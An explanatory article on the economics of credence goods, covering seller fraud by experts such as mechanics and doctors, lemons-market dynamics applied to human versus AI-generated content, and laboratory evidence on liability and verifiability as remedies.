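# Credence goods and verification costs: how markets handle quality that buyers cannot see, from repair shops to AI-generated content

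## Qualities that buyers cannot check, even after buying

A credence good is a good or service whose quality, or whose fit to the buyer's need, the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs, medical treatment, legal advice and organic food are the usual examples. Economists have studied such goods since the early 1970s, mostly with mechanics, doctors and food labels in mind. Generative AI has added a large group of new cases, because software can now produce a convincing essay, picture or legal memo for almost nothing, while checking who made it or whether it is right still takes money, time and skill. The money, time and skill needed to check quality are the verification cost, and most of the economics of credence goods follows from how large that cost is.

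### Search, experience and credence

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. In his scheme, buyers can establish the quality of a search good before they pay and that of an experience good only afterwards (Sheldon 2016, *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*). A coat is a search good because a shopper can try it on, while wine is an experience good because the buyer has to drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot learn even by using them. Winand Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a mechanic who changes brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver cannot tell from driving whether the change was needed.

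Most goods have qualities of more than one type, so it is often clearer to classify qualities than goods. *Credence attributes* (2010), a discussion paper from the Australian state agency Consumer Affairs Victoria, uses an orange as an example. The orange's size and colour are search qualities, its taste is an experience quality, and its pesticide residue is a credence attribute because eating the orange does not reveal it. The paper adds, following Darby and Karni, that the line between experience and credence qualities blurs when use reveals a quality only after a long time.

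Here, "cannot check" means "cannot check at a cost worth paying". A laboratory could measure the residue on the orange, but the test would cost far more than the fruit. Whether a quality can be checked also depends on the buyer, since a patient with medical training may be able to judge a diagnosis that another patient has to take on trust.

### What the buyer needs and what the buyer got

Economists use the term "credence goods" for two different problems, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes. In repairs, medicine and professional advice, buyers do not know what they need. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine. A taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city reaches the hotel, but may not know whether the route was longer than necessary. With organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna or low-emission electricity,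 buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. Human authorship presents this second problem, because a reader who wants a novel written by a person knows that without an expert's help but needs some assurance that the seller has provided one.

Sheldon describes this as the difference between diagnosis and treatment, and complains that research on food labels has focused almost entirely on treatment. The difference matters in practice because an inspector who visits the farm can vouch for every orange grown there, while checking a diagnosis means examining that particular patient or car again. Some purchases involve both problems. A client who pays for a contract review may not know how thorough a review the contract needed, or whether a lawyer or a chatbot did it.

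A seller who is also the expert can cheat in three ways, all of which can happen at a garage. Suppose a car breaks down because of either a fault that adjusting the motor will fix or one that requires a new engine.

- **Undertreatment** is giving the buyer less than the problem requires. The car needs an engine, the mechanic adjusts the motor, and the driver has a bill and a car that still does not work.
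- **Overtreatment** is giving the buyer more than the problem requires, at a cost greater than the added benefit. The car needs an adjustment and the mechanic replaces the engine.
- **Overcharging** is billing for a dearer service than the one delivered. The car needs an adjustment and gets one, and the driver pays for an engine.

Overtreatment and overcharging look the same to the driver, who gets a working car and a large bill either way. Their effects on others differ, because overtreatment wastes an engine, while overcharging at first only moves money from the driver to the garage. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out that overcharging also does damage eventually, when people who have paid too much start to put off repairs and check-ups. They open with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. This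 assures the driver that the mechanic really changed something, but only a driver who knows what a faulty part looks like can tell whether the old one was faulty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formal model of expert sellers starts from such differences in what the customer can observe.

Even undertreatment, the most visible of the three, is hard to prove. Emons notes that a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist undertreated the patient. The same problem makes it hard to measure how common cheating is. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which an average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. Overtreatment of uninformed patients could explain the gap, but so could doctors' families being healthier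 or less willing to have surgery.

### How bad sellers drive out good ones

Cheating harms more people than its direct victims. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows why, using the example of a used-car market with both good cars and bad ones ("lemons"). Buyers cannot tell which is which, so they pay the same price for all the cars, based on average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars still on sale drops. Economists call this loss of good sellers adverse selection.

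The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the economics prize that Akerlof shared that year, reduces the mechanism to two qualities, and illustrations make a convenient case. Suppose buyers value a human-made illustration at 100 and an AI-made one at 40. A human illustrator spends 70 on each picture and a seller of AI pictures spends 1. Nobody can tell the pictures apart, but everybody knows what share of them, call it *s*, comes from AI. The most a buyer will pay is the average value:

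100 × (1 − *s*) + 40 × *s* = 100 − 60*s*

When half the pictures come from AI, buyers pay 70, which exactly covers a human illustrator's costs, so illustrators stay in the market. When the AI share is 80%, buyers pay only 52, so illustrators leave. Only AI pictures remain, and the price falls to 40 once buyers realise this. The tipping point here is one half, because above that share the average value of a picture is less than an illustrator's cost.

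The share is also unlikely to stay at one half. At a price of 70, the illustrator only breaks even while the AI seller makes a profit of 69 on every picture, so more AI sellers would probably enter until illustrators leave the market.

Once the market has tipped, no seller is cheating anyone, since buyers pay 40 for pictures worth 40 to them. The loss is the illustrations that nobody draws any more, each of which would have been worth 30 more to its buyer than it cost to make. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

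With many grades of quality instead of two, a market can disappear. Akerlof supposed that the quality of cars was spread evenly between 0 and 2, that owners valued a car at its quality, and that buyers valued it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality *p*/2 and is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Prices above 2 attract no better cars, so nobody buys at any price.

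A used-car buyer who gets a lemon finds out and can avoid or denounce the dealer, but the buyer of a credence good never learns of the fault. Sellers therefore don't lose repeat customers by cheating, and buyers may be badly wrong about how much of the market is false. Consumer Affairs Victoria, using free-range eggs as its case study, notes that some false claims last for years and asks whether such markets are slow to settle or whether shoppers half know and pay anyway. In the illustration market, if buyers think the AI share is one half when it is really 80%, they keep paying 70 for pictures worth 52 to them on average. The illustrators survive, and buyers unknowingly lose 18 on the average purchase.

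### Whether origin is a quality at all

The example depends on the gap between 100 and 40. The two pictures look alike, so the gap must come from something they do not show. A buyer might care about origin for its own sake, about accuracy (whether this is the right species of mushroom), or about accountability, meaning that an identifiable person will answer for a mistake.

If buyers care only about how a picture looks on the wall, a human-made picture and an AI-generated one are worth the same to them, say 100. The AI-generated one costs 1 to make, so human illustrators still leave and the price still falls, this time towards 1, with buyers gaining nearly 99 a picture. Here a cheaper substitute displaces a more expensive one, and there is no information problem. The two cases look much the same from outside, and telling them apart requires knowing what buyers want, so an exodus of human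 sellers is not in itself evidence of adverse selection.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, had an AI design others on its own, and asked buyers how much of their own money they would pay to play each one. Buyers could not tell the two apart. They put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. They would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, a change that could easily be due to chance. Buyers would not pay extra for human design even when told that the human designer would receive the money.

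It is unclear how far this result generalizes. An AI coding agent produced both sets of games, so the experiment tests the effect of human direction, not the difference between human-made and AI-made work. People also played each game for about a minute. And buyers may care who made a painting or a memoir in a way that they don't for a falling-block game, which is something to use.

For art, the evidence leans the other way. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same painting as less likeable, less beautiful and less profound when researchers told them that AI had made it. The paper's own data come from an online test in which 11,123 people sorted 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Respondents judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time,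 while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The data don't show whether people liked a picture because they thought it was human-made or thought it was human-made because they liked it. Even among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, which shows that people can care a good deal about a credence attribute and still fail to act on it.

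Ratings and survey answers are not payments, though. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans, but they didn't have to spend any money. The games experiment involved real money, so it deserves more weight as evidence of what people will pay for a game, but it doesn't show what they would pay for a painting.

Origin can also matter because it reveals something about the maker. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) makes this point about early careers, when a person's work both builds skill and displays it to employers. AI output has a market value even when it signals nothing about the person who submits it. An advertising agency that wants a drawing for a poster may have no reason to ask who drew it, but if the agency sees that drawing in a job applicant's portfolio, it needs to know whether the applicant drew it.

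Wanting accuracy and accountability is much less a matter of taste than wanting a human author. A reader who doesn't care whether AI wrote a medical leaflet still wants the dose in it to be correct, and the leaflet looks the same whether the dose is right or wrong. If hardly anyone would pay for human authorship itself, the credence problem in AI-generated text would shrink, but much of it would remain.

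### Several qualities in one text

A single text, such as a gardening handbook from an online shop, usually has all three types of quality, and their verification costs differ widely.

| Quality of the handbook | Type | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Length, topics, price | Search | A few minutes with the listing and sample pages |
| Clear writing, enough depth | Experience | A few hours of reading |
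| Planting advice that works in the reader's own soil | Experience, shading into credence | A season or more, with the weather confusing the result |
| Correct statements about which sprays are safe | Credence | An expert's time, or a search through the research |
| A human author with the experience claimed | Credence | Drafts, records or witnesses that the reader does not have |

Readers try to infer the qualities in this table that are hard to check from those that are easy to check. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 low-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers raised AI authorship in 4.4% of them, and in 35.1% of those for books about generative AI. The reviews that raised it also complained more than other critical reviews about shallow content and poor presentation, which readers can see. Dibia argues that some reviewers use "AI-generated" just to mean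 formulaic. Some of the picture lovers studied by Chen and colleagues made the opposite inference, explaining that a work was too good for a machine to have made. Both inferences are unreliable because readers and viewers will fail to suspect good AI work and will wrongly suspect dull human authors.

Star ratings do not help buyers check these qualities, because they average what readers experienced. The book that drew the most suspicion in Dibia's sample had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews cited AI authorship. A few reviewers went beyond guessing and found chatbot replies pasted into the text, or looked for the author and concluded that no such person existed. Such checks take one reader some effort, but once the review is posted, later buyers can read the result before paying.

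## Working out which kind of cheating pays the seller

Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging are rarely all profitable for the same seller. Suppose a garage's customer cannot see the repair but pays only if the car runs afterwards. A dishonest mechanic will make an adjustment whenever that is enough and bill for a new engine, because fitting an unnecessary engine would bring in the same money at a higher cost. If the customer instead asks for the old parts and can recognise an engine, the mechanic can bill for an engine only by fitting one, and will fit an unnecessary one only if engines are more profitable than adjustments. Dulleck and Kerschbamer turned this contrast into a general model.

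### Two problems and two treatments

Each buyer in the model has either a minor problem or a major one, and knows only that the chance of a major one is *h*. The seller can provide a cheap treatment, which costs her *c* and solves only minor problems, or an expensive one, which costs her *C* and solves both. A solved problem is worth *v* to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Every visit to a seller costs the buyer *d*, which covers time, trouble and a fee for the diagnosis.

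Sellers first post a price for each treatment, *p* for the cheap one and *P* for the expensive one. Buyers see the prices and pick a seller, who diagnoses the problem without error, recommends a treatment, provides one and sends a bill. Leaving aside the price, the buyer gets:

| | Needs the cheap treatment | Needs the expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the cheap treatment | *v* | 0 |
| Gets the expensive treatment | *v* | *v* |

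The buyer notices something wrong in only one of the four cases, when a major problem gets the cheap treatment. Overcharging does not appear in the table because it changes only the bill.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer then make four assumptions:

- Customers are identical, with the same *h* and the same *v*.
- Customers commit themselves to the seller who makes the diagnosis. This is realistic for a fault inside a gearbox, where taking the thing apart is most of the job.
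- Liability holds, so the seller cannot provide the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one.
- Verifiability holds, so the seller cannot charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

Their main result is that identical customers and commitment, together with either liability or verifiability, are enough to end fraud at no cost and without any inspection. This is surprising because liability stops only undertreatment, verifiability stops only overcharging, and neither forbids overtreatment. The prices that sellers choose remove the incentive for the remaining kinds of fraud.

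### Why equal markups keep a seller honest

Under verifiability without liability, the customer can recognise the parts but has no claim against the garage if the car still does not run. Since the seller must bill for what she provides, she earns that treatment's markup (its price minus its cost), which is *P* − *C* for the expensive treatment and *p* − *c* for the cheap one, whatever the buyer needs. She therefore always provides the treatment with the larger markup, unless the markups are equal, in which case she gains nothing from choosing the wrong one. Buyers who know her costs can use the price list to predict, before they hand over the car, how she will treat them.

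The remaining step is to show that sellers would choose equal markups. A seller without competitors can charge buyers all that her service is worth to them, so her profit per buyer depends on the kind of price list she posts:

| Larger markup on | What she provides | Most that buyers will pay, on average | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | Always the expensive one | *v* − *d* | *v* − *d* − *C* |
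| Cheap treatment | Always the cheap one | (1 − *h*)*v* − *d* | (1 − *h*)*v* − *d* − *c* |
| Neither | Whichever the buyer needs | *v* − *d* | *v* − *d* − *c* − *h*(*C* − *c*) |

With equal markups, the seller earns (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*) more than with a price list that leads to overtreatment, and *h*[*v* − (*C* − *c*)] more than with one that leads to undertreatment. Both amounts are positive if major problems are worth solving, and each equals the waste the fraud would cause. Buyers who foresee the fraud pay less, so the seller would bear this waste herself.

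Competition also produces equal markups. A seller who attracts customers with unequal markups could switch to equal ones, give buyers a slightly better deal and keep the rest of the savings from eliminating waste. Only equal markups survive, and price-cutting then drives them to zero. Sellers are honest with or without competition, though competition determines whether they or the buyers get the gains.

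The proof's weak point is its added assumption that an indifferent seller will act honestly. Equal markups remove the reason to cheat but don't give the seller a reason to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reply that a slight feeling of guilt would be enough. That is plausible, but if the guilt is that slight, a small error in the markups could tip the seller one way or the other.

They also object that equal markups would mean adding as many dollars to the price of a fuse as to that of an engine, and customers would soon spread the word about a garage that did so. If convention keeps the markup on fuses low, garages earn more on engines, and overtreatment pays even when customers check the parts and refuse to pay for a car that does not run. Some pricing does fit the equal-markup rule, since many garages charge one hourly rate for all jobs and insurance brokers often earn similar margins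 on different policies. But where markups differ, sellers respond to the difference. Dulleck and colleagues cite research on Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe. It found that prescriptions responded to differences in markup even after accounting for patients' health.

Liability without verifiability leads to a flat price instead. The seller must solve the problem, so she provides the cheapest treatment that works, but she always bills for the higher-priced one. Buyers expect this and compare sellers only on that higher price. A monopolist sets it at *v* − *d*, while competing sellers push it down to their average cost, *c* + *h*(*C* − *c*). In effect, buyers insure one another, because those with minor problems pay more than their treatment costs and those with major problems pay less.

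When both liability and verifiability hold, the only fraud left is overtreatment, and any price list prevents it if the markup on the cheap treatment is at least as large as the markup on the expensive one. A taxi fare with a fixed starting charge works in roughly this way, because the driver can collect the charge again by finishing the trip and finding another passenger.

### The same market under three sets of rules

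In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) works out the predictions for a market in which four sellers compete for four buyers, using numbers mostly from Dulleck and colleagues. A solved problem is worth 10, half of all problems are major, the treatments cost 2 and 6, and diagnosis is free. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.60, a seller without customers gets nothing, and prices are whole numbers.

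With neither liability nor verifiability, a seller earns the most by always providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Buyers expect this and know their problem will be solved only half the time, which is worth 5 on average. They want at least 1.60 left over, so they will pay at most 3.40. Sellers therefore charge 3, since they would earn nothing at a price of 2. Buyers gain 2 on average, and sellers earn 1.

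With verifiability, sellers post prices of 3 and 7, a markup of 1 on each treatment. Buyers pay 5 on average, always get what they need and have 5 left. A rival who posted a larger markup on the expensive treatment would at best charge 7 for it every time, leaving buyers with 3. A rival who always provided the cheap treatment for 3 would leave them with 2.

With liability, buyers assume that they will pay the higher price, so sellers compete on that price alone and settle on 5, compared with an average cost of 4. Buyers with minor problems pay for an expensive treatment and get a cheap one, but this overcharging costs buyers nothing on average because the competitive price already reflects it.

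| Rule | Price of cheap / expensive treatment | What buyers get | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Irrelevant / 3 | Always the cheap treatment | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Verifiability | 3 / 7 | The treatment they need | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Liability | Irrelevant / 5 | The treatment they need | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Without either rule, each buyer and seller together lose 3. The whole loss comes from buyers with major problems. The right treatment would have cost 4 more and produced something worth 10, a net gain of 6, and half of the buyers needed it:

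*h* × [*v* − (*C* − *c*)] = 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3

This expression also appeared in the proof, where it measured what a seller gives up by posting a price list that leads to undertreatment. Giving every customer the expensive treatment would waste less here, (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*) = 2, because an unnecessary expensive treatment costs only 4 while an unsolved major problem costs 6.

Trade survives without rules only because solving the problem is worth so much to buyers. If it were worth 7, buyers would pay at most 1.90 for a treatment that works half the time, so no seller would provide one at a cost of 2. The market would close even though honest service would still produce an average gain of 3, which is Akerlof's lemons problem in a market for services.

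Removing competition changes who gains. In one version of the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, each buyer faces a single seller, who also gets 1.60 if there is no trade. Predicted prices rise to 8 under liability, and to 6 and 10 under verifiability. Under either rule the seller gets 4 and the buyer 2, so the total is still 6. With neither rule the market closes, because a seller could earn only 1 at a price of 3, which is less than the 1.60 she gets by not trading. These predictions assume that players care only about money. In the laboratory, verifiability helped the students far less than liability did.

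### When customers differ

If customers differ and the seller has no close competitors, overtreatment can return as a way to charge different people different prices. Suppose a garage can prove which treatment it provided. Half of its customers have newer cars, with a 60% chance of the major problem, and half have older cars, with a 90% chance. The other numbers are the same as before, so every customer will pay up to 8.40 on average (10 minus the 1.60 they would get by staying away).

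An older car costs the garage 5.60 on average, so a single honest price list that attracts everyone can have a markup of at most 2.80. The garage earns more with two lists. The first charges 6 and 10, a markup of 4 on each treatment. Owners of newer cars are just willing to accept it, because they pay 8.40 on average. Owners of older cars would pay 9.60 on average under that list, so the garage instead offers them the expensive treatment for 8.40, without a serious diagnosis. The average profit per customer rises to 3.20, and one older car in ten gets an expensive treatment it did not need.

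The garage cannot offer the owners of older cars an honest diagnosis at a lower markup, because the owners of newer cars would take that offer too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the same logic leads to undertreatment when customers differ in how much they value a solution rather than in their risk. They concede that probably no industry works exactly this way. The nearest case they give is computer retail, where warehouses sell a few models cheaply and specialist dealers charge more and give advice. Competition removes the problem, since sellers who price at cost cannot discriminate between customers.

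### When a second opinion is cheap

Customers who can easily go elsewhere can undermine the flat price that liability produces. Suppose that half of all problems are minor, each diagnosis costs the buyer 1, and competing garages charge everyone 4, their average cost. A new garage then offers minor repairs for 2.50 and prices major ones so high that nobody accepts. A buyer who tries this garage first, and goes to one of the others if the problem is major, expects to spend 1 + 0.5 × 2.50 + 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 4.75, compared with 5 for going straight to a flat-price garage.

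All buyers therefore try the specialist first. The other garages soon see only major problems, which cost 6 to fix, and raise their price to 6. Competition among specialists lowers the price of a minor repair to 2. Buyers then spend 5.50 on average, which is 0.50 more than before the specialist offered a lower price. Nobody cheats in this market, and the increase pays for the second diagnosis that half of the buyers now need.

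This division of labour between sellers of small and large repairs comes from *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993). Backyard garages and certified dealers are a rough real-world example. In the model, sellers specialise instead of charging a flat price when a diagnosis costs less than (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*), which is 2 with these numbers. Above that level, a specialist could not charge enough to cover her costs and still attract buyers. The split also does not occur when treatment is verifiable, because sellers can then price each treatment close to its cost and buyers have no reason to keep looking.

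Overcharging returns if law or custom holds prices in a narrow range, so that no specialist can undercut the others. Sellers then overcharge some buyers with minor problems, and buyers reject some recommendations of the expensive treatment. An honest recommendation brings the seller a small but certain profit, while a false one brings a larger profit, but only if the buyer accepts it. In equilibrium the two earn the same average profit, so both the overcharging and the rejections continue.

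How useful second opinions are depends on what they cost. Wolinsky found that customer search tends to discipline experts when search and diagnosis are cheap, and that reputation tends to do so when they are expensive. In the 1991 draft of that paper, Wolinsky linked this to how experts charge. Binding estimates in advance suit markets where diagnosis is cheap and accurate, while billing afterwards suits other markets. But cheaper search does not reliably help. In a 2020 working paper, Obradovits and Plaickner found that total welfare may be highest when search costs are large.

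Buyers who search among experts can also face both overtreatment and undertreatment in the same market. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models opportunistic experts who overtreat to earn a larger margin now, or undertreat because a customer whose problem remains unsolved may come back. A larger share of ethical experts can leave buyers worse off, because buyers become more willing to accept any expert's recommendation, which makes cheating more profitable for the remaining opportunists.

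### When the seller is too busy or not busy enough

The cost of a treatment includes the seller's time, and the value of that time depends on whether other customers are waiting. In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Winand Emons analyzed this for experts who have a fixed number of hours and charge separately for diagnosis and repair, when buyers can verify both services.

Suppose that a diagnosis takes one hour and costs the customer 60, while a repair takes three hours. A mechanic with more customers than she can serve compares earnings per hour, so she is honest only if a repair costs 180, which also earns her 60 an hour. At 240, a repair earns her 80 an hour, and she repairs every car that comes in. At 120, it earns her 40 an hour, and she leaves some faulty cars unrepaired to fit in more diagnoses. For a mechanic with empty hours, an extra repair costs nothing, so any charge for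 repairs tempts her to do unnecessary ones, and she is honest only if repairs are free.

Emons nevertheless concluded that the market can keep experts honest in both situations. If there are too few experts, they charge as much as buyers will pay, at equal hourly rates for both services. If there are too many, a price war drives both charges to zero. The prediction for scarce experts is believable, but garages with spare capacity do not repair cars for free. Emons's conclusion also depends on there being exactly enough work to fill the time of a whole number of experts. Emons notes that if there is enough work for seven and a half experts and eight are in business, no stable set of prices exists. This leaves a warning that sellers with too little work have both the time and a reason to overtreat.

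Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite some supporting evidence from surgery, a finding that, other things equal, 10% more surgeons per person goes with about 3% more operations, although surgeons may also settle where patients want more surgery. They end by advising customers to choose an expert with a long queue. This protects well against overtreatment, but a rushed expert who earns more per hour from diagnosis than from treatment may provide too little treatment.

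### When buyers do not know the seller's costs

All the results that rely on markups assume that buyers know what each treatment costs the seller, but in practice buyers see only prices. In the worked example, the honest prices were 3 and 7. A skilled mechanic who charges those prices but can do the expensive repair for 5 instead of 6 earns 1 on the cheap repair and 2 on the expensive one, so she overtreats. A slow mechanic whose expensive repair costs 6.50 earns only 0.50 on it, so she undertreats unless the law stops her. No single price list can make both of them honest, and a customer who cannot tell them apart learns little from the prices.

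In *Why Don't People Trust Experts?*, Hilger (2016) found that adding hidden costs to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model guarantees some mistreatment in a wide range of markets. This objection is more serious than the others because competition does not obviously fix the problem and it applies to almost every repair shop and clinic. It could also explain why fraud is common in markets where customers can see what they get.

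Verifiability may still be worth having when the seller is liable for solving the problem. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li and Ouyang (2016) studied a single liable seller, whose cost of major repairs is either low or high, and buyers who may refuse her recommendation. With liability but no verifiability, the seller does not overcharge in the equilibrium that is best for her, but only because buyers often refuse expensive repairs. They accept them with a probability equal to the loss from an untreated minor problem divided by the loss from an untreated major one. If those losses are 2 and 10, buyers accept one expensive recommendation in five, and four out of five major problems stay unsolved.

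Adding verifiability makes buyers more willing to accept repairs. It also leads to overtreatment when the seller is likely to have high costs, because a low-cost seller then profits from expensive repairs that buyers do not need. Li and Ouyang found that welfare still rises, because the gain from solving more major problems exceeds the cost of the unnecessary repairs.

Assuming that a buyer has either a minor or a major problem also makes the market look better than it is. *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods* (Liu and Ma, 2022) instead allows a continuous range of possible losses and finds that some go unrepaired in every equilibrium.

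### Diagnosing a real market

The simple version of the model is still a good guide to which kind of cheating to look for. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field experiments in which researchers posed as ordinary customers. In one study, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, while 11% overcharged, for example by adding fake fees or tampering with the meter. A meter makes it hard to bill for distance not driven, so most of the cheating consisted of driving farther than necessary. Computer repairers in Austria cheated mostly by billing for hours they had not worked, and less often by replacing parts unnecessarily. Customers can inspect a part, but they cannot see how long someone worked in a back room. In Switzerland, 50 of 180 dentists recommended treatment to a patient who needed none.

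For a market that nobody has studied, the following questions narrow down the likely fraud.

1. Would the buyer notice an unsolved problem, and could the buyer make the seller pay for it? If not, undertreatment is possible. A warranty helps only if it lasts until the fault would show, and a long one may make the buyer careless.
2. Can the buyer prove which service the seller delivered? If not, but the seller must solve the problem, expect overcharging and not overtreatment. If the answer to both questions is no, expect cheap work at the expensive price.
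3. If the buyer can prove what the seller delivered, which service has the larger markup? Expect too much of that service, except where liability rules out undertreatment.
4. How busy is the seller? For a busy one, compare earnings per hour instead of markups. For an idle one, suspect any extra paid work.
5. Do costs differ between sellers in ways that buyers cannot see? If so, a price list that keeps one seller honest may tempt another to cheat.
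6. Can the seller offer different deals to different groups without losing them to a competitor? If so, check what each group gets, because an honest diagnosis may be reserved for some of them.
7. Is another diagnosis cheap compared with (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*)? If so, a flat price is unlikely to last, and sellers will probably specialise.

The contract review could also come from a law firm that bills by the hour. Liability is weak because a missed clause may cause trouble only years later, or never. The client also cannot prove who did the work or how long it took. The answers to the first two questions are therefore both no, and the likely fraud is charging a lawyer's price for a chatbot's review. A flat fee would stop the firm from padding its hours, but without effective liability the firm would still earn most by doing as little as possible.

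## Choosing a remedy: what experiments with human and AI sellers show

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, liability and verifiability are equally good remedies for fraud. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Liability worked almost as well as the model predicts, but verifiability hardly helped.

The students formed groups of four buyers and four sellers and kept their roles for 16 rounds. They traded in the market from the worked example, where the treatments cost 2 and 6 and anyone who did not trade got 1.60. After each round, buyers saw their earnings and could tell from them whether the treatment had worked. Participants earned 14 euros on average.

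The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four market features, each switched on or off: liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. Competition let buyers choose among four sellers instead of facing one at random, and reputation let them recognise sellers they had dealt with before.

### Liability worked and verifiability did not

The results below are for the market without competition or reputation. Undertreatment is the share of major problems that got the cheap treatment. Overcharging is the share of buyers with minor problems who got the cheap treatment but were charged for the expensive one, counting only cases where the two prices differed.

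| Rule | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Possible gains achieved | Buyer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% | 2.37 |

The model predicts no trade in the first row and full trade in the others. Without rules, the market did better than predicted, partly because 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. With verifiability alone, it did far worse than predicted. In both cases, buyers earned less than the 1.60 they would have had by not trading, and they were slow to notice. They traded again in the next round 57% of the time after a treatment that worked, and still did so 32% of the time after undertreatment.

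Liability barely changed overcharging, but this cost buyers little because most sellers set their two prices close together. Buyers paid more for the protection, an average of 7.77 compared with 7.08 without rules.

The result also undercuts the folk advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer endorsed this advice in 2006 but conceded in 2011, writing with Sutter, that it could not be an effective remedy.

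One reason for caution is that liability was perfect in the laboratory. A liable seller could not undertreat, so buyers never had to complain or sue. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court can hardly measure whether a patient is still in pain, and that a treatment's outcome often depends on how the customer behaves afterwards.

### Why sellers did not post honest prices

Verifiability keeps sellers honest only if both treatments have the same markup, and sellers posted equal markups in only about 4% of cases. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and her customer would each earn 3 on average. But the markups are 4 and 2 respectively, so the seller earns more by undertreating.

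Equal markups did not guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a minor problem ends up with 6 after the cheap treatment and 2 after the expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than her customer can overtreat to remove the difference at no cost to herself. Sellers overtreated in 38% of cases at these prices, compared with 5% in the verifiability market as a whole. The model's prediction that an indifferent seller stays honest holds if she feels slight guilt, but slight envy is enough to reverse it.

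Later work by the same three economists, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, explains why liability does not have this weakness. A liable seller charges for the expensive treatment whichever one she provides. Providing it unnecessarily would cost her 4 and leave the buyer no worse off, so neither a selfish nor a spiteful seller has a reason to do it.

### What reputation and competition added

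Without rules, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. But the undertreatment rate stayed above 50%, so the extra trade raised sellers' earnings and left buyers no better off. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller, and a buyer whose problems had all been minor could not tell that the seller undertreated major ones. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments on experience goods, where buyers always detect cheating and reputation has a much larger effect.

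Competition lowered prices by about 2 and raised trade to 73% without rules and to 99% under liability. It did not make sellers more honest. Without rules, competing sellers undertreated 73% of buyers with major problems, and the market achieved 13% of the possible gains. Under verifiability, competition raised the share of possible gains achieved from 16% to 34%, but liability achieved 84% without competition. Under liability, competing sellers earned less than they would have by staying out of the market, so prices that low might not last where sellers can leave.

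### When the diagnosis may be wrong

The sellers in this experiment always knew what the buyer needed, but real experts often do not, and liability can then cause overtreatment. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues studied this with 576 participants in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (2023). In their market, 40% of problems were major, and solving a problem was worth 150. The two treatments cost 20 and 60, and a seller whose cheaper treatment failed had to pay the buyer 50.

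Take prices of 60 and 100, which give both treatments a markup of 40, and a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time. When it indicates a minor problem, the chance that the problem is really major is

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 22%

The cheap treatment then earns the seller 40 minus an expected penalty of 11, or 29, while the expensive one earns a guaranteed 40. A selfish seller will ignore the diagnosis and always provide the expensive treatment. That is wasteful because it costs 40 more and prevents an average loss of only 33. Doctors who order tests mainly to avoid lawsuits behave similarly.

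Cutting the price of the expensive treatment to 80 solves the problem, because its markup falls to 20 and following the diagnosis becomes profitable again. The participants largely behaved as predicted. Less precise diagnoses led to less appropriate treatment, and fewer buyers were willing to trade. Liability therefore works best with a larger markup on the cheap treatment, especially where experts are often unsure.

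### Fraud outside the laboratory

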